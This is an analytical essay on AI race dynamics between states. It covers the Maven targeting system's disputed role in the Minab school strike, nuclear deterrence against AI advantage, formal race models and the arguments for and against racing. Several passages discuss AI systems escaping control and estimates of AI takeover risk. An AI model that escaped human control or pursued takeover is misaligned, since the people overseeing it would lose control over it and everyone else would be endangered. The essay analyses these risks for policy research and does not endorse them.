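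The war between the United States and Iran is a serious problem for the premise that a lead in AI turns into power. The United States had better AI, far stronger conventional forces and an enemy without nuclear weapons. Iran still offset part of that advantage by threatening shipping, which did not require comparable AI. However, one war cannot settle the question, and Maven, the US military's AI system, is far less capable than the systems people worry about most.

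Maven may also have contributed to one of the worst American attacks on civilians in decades. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although a wall apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

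AI's part in the strike is disputed. In March, former military officials told Albergotti that people were to blame. They thought the site had probably come from a target list that analysts had built over decades, and that software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake. But in September, officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some staff had wrongly expected it to flag outdated records (summarised in Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies.

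David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision in the AI-assisted Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

The accounts are partly compatible. People kept bad data and approved the strike, while Maven apparently moved the error through the process so fast that there was little time to check it. Torpey adds that the command running the war had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from such a team reviewed the site beforehand. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Nothing suggests that Maven pursued goals of its own, but an AI system that does what a government wants can still help that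 government kill people it never meant to target.

### The idea of a decisive advantage

The strongest fears about rival states concern future systems. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the speed at which AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it would heavily affect whether anyone gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one that allowed complete world domination. Competitors could copy each advance if the transition took decades, but if it took days, the leading project could finish before the next one had properly begun. A transition of months or years could go either way.

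Bostrom also doubted that a state would necessarily use such an advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the world. Leaders may be unwilling to accept the losses and risks of a takeover, disagree among themselves or be content with less. An AI system with a single goal might have fewer reasons to hold back, so in this respect a decisive advantage looks more dangerous if a misaligned system has it than if a government does.

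Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to speed up all other research, including weapons research. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition, whose weapons were some 20 to 30 years ahead, lost a few dozen tanks and destroyed about 3,000 Iraqi ones. Aschenbrenner thinks a state with superintelligence could even defeat a nuclear power, for example by sending huge numbers of tiny drones to find and sabotage its nuclear weapons.

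*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat others in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. For example, it might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy another country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

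Nuclear powers deter attack by ensuring that some of their weapons would survive it. They hide missiles in submarines and on trucks that move around. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that an attacker could find the submarines, and might locate the trucks too. A missile defence system designed with AI could then stop any missiles that survived the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues present these as possibilities rather than forecasts, and the argument that AI could let one state dominate the world depends heavily on them.

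### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. His essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* appears in a collection from the research organisation RAND, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). It covers AI from current models to superintelligence.

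Nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has about 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. The United States, despite its superiority, has failed to make North Korea's government give them up. Fearon writes that before 1945 a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

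An AI lead would change this only if it let a state destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or stop nearly all of those the enemy launched in return. In a surprise attack, the attacker would have to find and hit submarines, trucks, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation.

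To be confident of destroying a country's entire nuclear arsenal, an attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying each weapon. If the country has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37 percent (0.99^100). Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives. The attacker would not know these probabilities with any confidence, and one surviving weapon could destroy a city.

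The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, keep bombers in the air, or move submarines to places the attacker's navy cannot reach, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China. It can isolate its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. It can also make some choices at random. If a general picks a route by flipping a coin in private, an AI cannot predict the result without information about the coin, however intelligent it is.

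Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel among more decoys than a defence can track. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

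Fearon compares some arguments about superintelligence to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything physics allows, there is no defence against it and little point in debating policy. Fearon admits having no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but considers such an AI far-fetched.

The reply is most convincing against the claim that one state could safely conquer another nuclear power, but other dangers remain. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a country without them or a reliable nuclear ally could still face coercion or invasion. AI might also help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent would not risk destruction to defend. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could disable American forces early. But AI would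 help defenders too, and Fearon guesses that it would help them more, since an attacking army has to cross open ground.

A country may also need years to put countermeasures in place, such as new submarines or redesigned command systems, and an intelligence explosion might happen faster than that. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike would still be unlikely because no leader could be sure that it would work. But in a crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike, and even a mistaken fear could lead to war.

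According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, neither Washington nor Beijing will rule the world by winning the AGI race if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, but if AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins.

### Theft, copying and slow adoption

A lead must also last long enough to be useful, and leads in AI are hard to keep. Spies helped the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but it still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. By contrast, someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished model. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts therefore expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

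Stealing a model does not make a country equal to its rival, because it still needs chips to run the model. A country that can run only a tenth as many copies will do less research with them and operate fewer agents. The stolen copy also stops improving unless the thief can develop it further, while the original developer moves on to the next version. Competitors can also catch up without theft by reading published research, hiring experts or working out methods themselves once they know something is possible.

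The value of a lead depends on how fast technology advances. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if nobody slows it down. At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of ordinary progress. The same lead would give a country the 20-year advantage in Aschenbrenner's example only if progress were about 34 times as fast as usual. The country would also have to turn the new ideas into weapons before its lead disappeared.

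Turning AI's weapon designs into military power is slow. A superintelligent system might design a good drone swarm in an afternoon, but people would still have to build factories, obtain materials, train soldiers and settle disputes between the organisations involved. Fearon therefore thinks the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country best uses AI to reform its arms industry. How well a country does this depends at least as much on its politics as on its AI models. Robots could eventually do more of the work, but people would first have to build them and agree to rely on them.

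Software is the main exception because an AI system can copy a new hacking tool and use it around the world within hours, without needing a factory. A short lead could therefore matter much more in cyberattacks than in conventional war. However, the 2025 campaign and the tests of Mythos Preview are still far from showing that one country could disable another.

Some people argue that a lead is valuable for a different reason, that it would give the leading country time to make its systems safe. But Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the RAND collection, thinks China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

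## Does racing make loss of control more likely?

A lead gives a developer time for safety work only if the developer is willing to give up some of the lead. Most researchers who model AI races conclude that competition makes developers less willing to do so, which makes loss of control more likely. The size of the increase depends on how badly each developer wants to beat the others and how much speed it gains by doing less safety work.

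### A simple model of the race

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, which represents its talent and resources, is a random number between zero and some maximum. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

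A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how bad it would be for a rival to win. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Two governments that each expected the other to conquer them would have an enmity close to 1.

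Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a company may know its budget and staff but not whether its approach will lead to AGI. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ is the maximum capability. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 rather than 1 − *e*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
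- The team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium no team can do better by changing its own choice, so the gain must equal the loss. Solving *se*/µ = 1/*n* gives:

*s* = µ/(*en*)

The safety level *s* cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever the formula gives 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

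When the maximum capability is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the risk of disaster 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. But if three more teams join at that lower enmity, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous.

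The risk also depends on how much capability matters (µ). If µ were 2, differences in capability would usually decide the race, and a team would gain less by cutting corners. Two teams would then take full precautions even with an enmity of 1.

These percentages depend on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that full precautions remove all danger, so they are not forecasts. Under that assumption, a team with no rivals would never cause a disaster. But if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, even a slow and careful project could lose control of one.

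### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
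| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, has to treat itself as average. If it learns that it is weak, it can win only by cutting corners on safety, and sometimes all the teams are weak, so even the winner has cut corners. When every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from close races, because the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes full precautions, but one only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent risk of disaster.

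Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states, so the state with the higher score does not always win. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. At a decisiveness of 1, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52 percent chance of winning, and at 20 its chance is 88 percent. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners does more to help a state win.

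Luck also affects whether openness makes a race safer. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this benefit outweighs the danger of close races unless decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, public knowledge of both states' capabilities was safer than private knowledge up to a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

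The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40.

Published tests of American and Chinese models give each side a fairly good idea of the other's AI capabilities, though neither knows exactly what the other has not released. It is much less clear how decisive a lead would be. A government that expects an intelligence explosion will think a lead of a few months could be decisive, and will have more reason to cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could therefore create danger even if the progress never comes.

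### When better safety techniques raise the risk

Better safety techniques can make a race more dangerous by encouraging states to deploy systems they would otherwise hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting lets it learn more but gives its rival a chance to win.

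In one of their examples, enmity is only 0.3 and one state is ahead. Both states wait if deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the state that is behind catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. But if researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent, both states find it worth deploying immediately. With the other numbers in the example, the total risk of disaster then rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent.

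Further improvements in safety techniques would reduce the total risk, because both states are already deploying the most powerful version and cannot respond by deploying a riskier one. Better techniques are also more likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter rivals may deploy dangerous systems even without them. The worst case is a partial fix that persuades cautious states to deploy. Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour, so real states could behave less safely.

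The models disagree about whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Armstrong and colleagues find that a narrow lead is dangerous when everyone can see it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, if enmity is high and its weaker technology still has a fair chance of success. It gambles because it does not expect to win by being careful. If it catches up, it understands the technology better and can get the same performance more safely. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up. We therefore cannot tell from these models whether the world is safer with China eight months behind the United States or level with it.

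### Does a worse disaster slow the race?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with an enmity of 1 think a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory, but even bitter enemies might prefer defeat to extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, and allows a disaster to be much worse than defeat, even if the winner takes everything. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states race if they are nearly level and think losing control would not be too harmful, and both pause if they think it would be harmful enough.

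Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a race that is already under way. A disaster would hurt both states equally, whichever of them caused it, so the harm cancels out when a state compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore does not slow the race.

The harm from a disaster cancels out only if the disaster is equally likely whichever state goes first. A state that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to let the rival win, while one that thinks its rival is reckless has more reason to hurry. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. Whether racing adds to the danger is a separate question from whether a government should race anyway.

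### What people do in simulated races

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and the unsafe move also paid more. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but risked losing everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

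The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not another. A player's unsafe moves put only that player's winnings at risk, so the game did not include a shared disaster.

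AI agents are not yet a good substitute for people in such studies. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game, and the models behaved very differently from one another. Some could state the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs.

A role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising comes closer to real politics. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chooses policy actions and divides its research effort between projects. A facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

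Companies in these games usually raced one another. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own research. Governments reacted slowly, and players often broke agreements to slow down. Teams that lost the race sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, and even then a roll of the dice usually decided whether the most advanced AI was safe.

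The games are better evidence of how a race might unfold than of how likely it is to end badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators who supplied the findings had also helped create the game, and they filled in the standard report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk.

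### Does safety cost speed?

Every race model described here assumes that taking more care lowers a developer's chance of winning. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states explicitly that rivals cut alignment to the minimum if it slows the growth of capabilities. But some alignment work makes models more useful. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train models to follow instructions. People preferred answers from one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

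Competition encourages developers to make AI agents follow instructions, because customers want agents that do. Other precautions, such as long tests before release, constant monitoring and secure test environments, take time or money and mostly protect against rare failures that customers may never see. A race could therefore produce models that are more obedient in everyday use while leaving developers less prepared for the failures that matter most.

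### More than one winner

The idea of a single winner is also doubtful. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often developed the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Each then had to roll for safety, and the game ended badly if any of them failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because it has so many peaceful uses. Several countries can benefit at once from better medicine or software, which should lower hostility.

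Having several winners does not necessarily make the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states take less care when the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, because each state's precautions then protect against only part of the danger. The incidents of 2026 already involved models from at least five developers.

Having more developers also creates more chances for a mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose that five developers each build the same dangerous system, test it honestly and have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5). This can happen even if the developers are not rivals. Real developers use similar tests and tend to make the same mistakes, which would bring the figure closer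 to 10 percent.

A single winner is most plausible if AI improves extremely fast. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that loss of control is also most likely in that case, because people would have little time to develop ways of controlling the system. So if AI does improve fast enough to make winning look so valuable, racing is also more dangerous.

### Who chooses the safety level?

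Companies make most of the decisions about testing and release, whereas in the models governments choose a safety level. These companies compete with others in their own country as well as abroad, so a model with only two teams may understate the pressure to cut corners. In the games, American elections also disrupted long-term plans.

A government can reduce competitive pressure among domestic AI companies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which leaves fewer competitors. Common testing rules could have a similar effect, since no domestic company could then gain an advantage by testing less, but the rules would not apply to foreign competitors.

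### Have developers cut their testing?

There is some evidence that competition has shortened safety testing, though it mostly concerns competition between companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities. One tester had six months to test GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. If so, the shorter tests may not have been worse.

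The same month, OpenAI changed its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Armstrong and colleagues had described how a race could reach a dangerous equilibrium in much this way, with each team lowering its safety a little in response to the others. Tan also points to safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because they thought release dates were coming before safety.

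The failures of 2026 are harder to blame on competition. Fear of competitors could explain Anthropic's 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests after the server crash in July, but so could overconfidence or carelessness. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare how carefully a company tests its models when a competitor is about to release a model and when no competitor is.

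Developers sometimes hold back despite competition. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026, although selling it widely would have brought in money. In November, it announced that it had delayed training its next model so that it could improve security and alignment.

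## When is it rational to risk losing control rather than fall behind?

A government that knows racing makes loss of control more likely might still have good reason to race. It may think that a rival's victory would be almost as bad as losing control, or that a careless rival would lose control of its own AI anyway. Whether racing is rational depends on how much safety the country would gain by slowing down, how much of its lead it would give up, and how bad it would be to lose to the rival.

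### The case for racing

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead over rivals makes AI development safer. He thinks the most dangerous period is the intelligence explosion, when developers have to control systems smarter than themselves. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months during it, or move much of its computing power from improving its models to aligning them. If the lead were only two months, the country would have no time to spare and would almost certainly rush on.

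The argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to whoever leads.
2. A rival will try to build it.
3. No treaty can reliably stop the rival.
4. A country that races can build a long lead.
5. It will then spend part of that lead on safety, and the extra time will help.

Aschenbrenner defends the third premise by contrasting AI treaties with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could have gained much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly broke an AI treaty could win outright. Aschenbrenner would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. Under that deal, China would accept safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

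A related argument is that a careful winner is better than a careless one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic has also said that democracies must lead in AI. But Amodei's essay calls for slower progress so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. A person can therefore want a careful country to stay ahead without wanting it to go as fast as possible.

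The fifth premise is the weakest. It requires a government that has raced hard for a lead to give some of it up just when the next advance looks most valuable. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses a company with a lead of one to 12 months and assumes that its leaders would by default accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chances of winning.

The fourth premise is also doubtful. Most estimates put the current American lead at four to nine months, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to two years. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) considers five plans and guesses that the risk of AI takeover is 7 percent if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and 75 percent under the plan with the least political support. The plan in which a company uses a lead of two to nine months falls in the middle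 of the five.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' main assumptions, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival, but argue that these are reasons not to race. Three dangers follow. A rival that expects to lose its independence has reason to attack before the project is finished. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its own country if it escaped control. Finally, a race to defend democracy could end it. The few people in charge of a system that stayed under control would have power over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier, and they would have developed the system quickly and in secret, with no say for the public.

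The weakest assumption is that governments will recognize the danger of superintelligence as well as its military advantage. A government can believe that superintelligence wins wars and still trust its engineers to control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that progress fast enough to be decisive is also the hardest to control. This is a good reason to worry, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

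One example shows why the probability matters. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build the system.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list four assumptions behind racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage, national security depends on who controls it, and another country is racing or probably will. They grant all four at first and argue that racing would still be much more dangerous than its supporters admit.

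Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's best argument is that racing gives safety researchers less time with each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have only half as long before the next generation arrives. This answers supporters of racing, who say that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because researchers need powerful models both to study and to help with the work. Much safety research also consists of testing for dangerous behaviour, which does little good if competition prevents the developer from holding back a model that fails.

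They add that even if AI were aligned, governments would still have to keep powerful systems away from criminals, reassure the loser of the race, and stop people from gradually handing so many decisions to AI that nobody was really in charge. Laws and agreements take time, and faster AI progress does little to speed them up.

The argument does not address what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on this because they think that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly warns that treating AI as a matter of national survival helps to create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner describes. But a government may reasonably think that its rival will probably race regardless, and it needs to know how confident it must be to justify racing too.

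### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the arguments fit together. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a government values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at *v*, which falls from 1 to 0 as enmity rises. The rival is racing and has a 30 percent chance of losing control of its system if it wins the race.

- If the government races too, it has a 30 percent chance of losing control of its own system, and the rival has a 20 percent chance of being first. The government wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the rival with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Racing is therefore worth 0.56 + 0.14*v*.
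- If the government slows down alone, its own risk falls to 10 percent, but the rival's chance of being first rises to 50 percent. Slowing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7*v*, or 0.45 + 0.35*v*.

If the government slows down alone, the total risk of disaster falls from 30 to 20 percent. But its own chance of winning safely also falls, from 56 to 45 percent, while the rival's rises from 14 to 35 percent. Let *v* be the value the government places on a safe win by the rival, on a scale where disaster is 0 and its own safe win is 1. Racing is better only if *v* is below about 0.52 (0.11 ÷ 0.21).

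If both countries slow down, each has a 10 percent risk, and the rival again has a 20 percent chance of being first. The result is 0.72 + 0.18*v*, which beats both other options for any *v* from 0 to 1.

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the advice:

| Change to one input | Racing beats slowing alone if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.52 |
| Slowing cuts the government's own risk only to 20%, not 10% | 0.76 |
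| Racing carries a 40% risk, not 30% | 0.14 |
| The rival has a 60% risk of losing control, not 30% | 0.92 |
| Slowing raises the rival's chance of being first only to 30%, not 50% | −1 |

People who worry mainly about misaligned AI usually think racing is very risky and extra time would help a lot. They also tend to give *v* a higher value, because people would at least survive a rival's victory. People who worry mainly about a rival state's AI give *v* a low value and think a country that slows down will quickly lose its lead.

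How far a country falls behind by slowing down is easier to investigate than the value of *v*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures have too small an effect on the race to matter, and may not slow America down at all. If so, the last row of the table is closer to the truth, and racing makes sense only for a government that thinks losing is far worse than a disaster. The effect may differ between measures, since a test before release takes much less time than a long pause in training.

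The careful-winner argument is appealing because a rival could lose control of its own AI. Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) compares misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad, so a rival that builds it first has won nothing. But the misaligned AI would harm everyone else too, so a careful country still has reason to hurry. It must stay careful while it hurries, however, and in the example, a government that races becomes exactly as dangerous as its rival.

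Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid the trade-off by racing first and slowing down later. If a government could keep the rival's chance of being first at 20 percent and also cut its own risk to 10 percent, racing would be better than slowing down alone at any *v* up to 1. The plan therefore depends heavily on whether leaders would really slow down once they were ahead.

Developers and governments can also change the inputs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a set probability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States become more resilient and better able to counter an enemy's AI, rather than try to win the race or restrict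 its pace. In the example, this would make defeat less terrible, which would raise *v* and weaken the reason to race.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Both countries may prefer a joint slowdown and still fail to achieve one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it trusted the other to slow down, while in a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each would race only if it doubted that the other would slow down.

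*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a condition that separates the two. In its model, two identical countries choose between normal development and accelerated development, which is faster but neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, *c*, because of the added danger. A country that develops normally has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating one that accelerates.

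If the other country is developing normally, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than *c*, and a problem of trust if it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20. Both countries will accelerate if they estimate *c* at 15, but a joint slowdown can last if they estimate it at 25.

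Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until one of them builds AGI. With a cost of 15, accelerating still brings a net gain of 5 if AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, a joint slowdown is stable as long as normal development earns at least 0.56 more per round than accelerating unilaterally (5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9). If the chance is 50 percent, normal development must earn at least 5 more. Cooperation is therefore harder when both sides think AGI is close. In this version, each country chooses a policy once and keeps to it.

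In the single-round model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, because both will suffer the full harm anyway. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second reckless project might add to the danger. In the worked example it does, so slowing down alone still reduces the danger. Their model also assumes that both governments agree about the risks and rewards, but the American and Chinese governments may not. Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

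*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post, compares winning with the present situation, in which nobody has superintelligence. If a disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a problem of trust once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50 percent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. The harm from losing does not affect the threshold, because a country whose rival has stopped will not lose the race by stopping too. But fear of losing makes a country want more assurance that its rival has stopped.

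The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence cannot be copied for AI. A country under nuclear attack can fire back with weapons it already has, but a country without superintelligence could not build it in time to respond to a rival that had it. Ash has a point about how dangerous misplaced trust would be, but this does not show that a country would race against a rival it knew had stopped.

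Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and adjust its payoffs. At first, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then only as good as mutual restraint. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, mainly because of the benefits of cooperation, which turns the race into a stag hunt. A sceptic would reject this last step, because they do not assess how likely countries are to cooperate enough.

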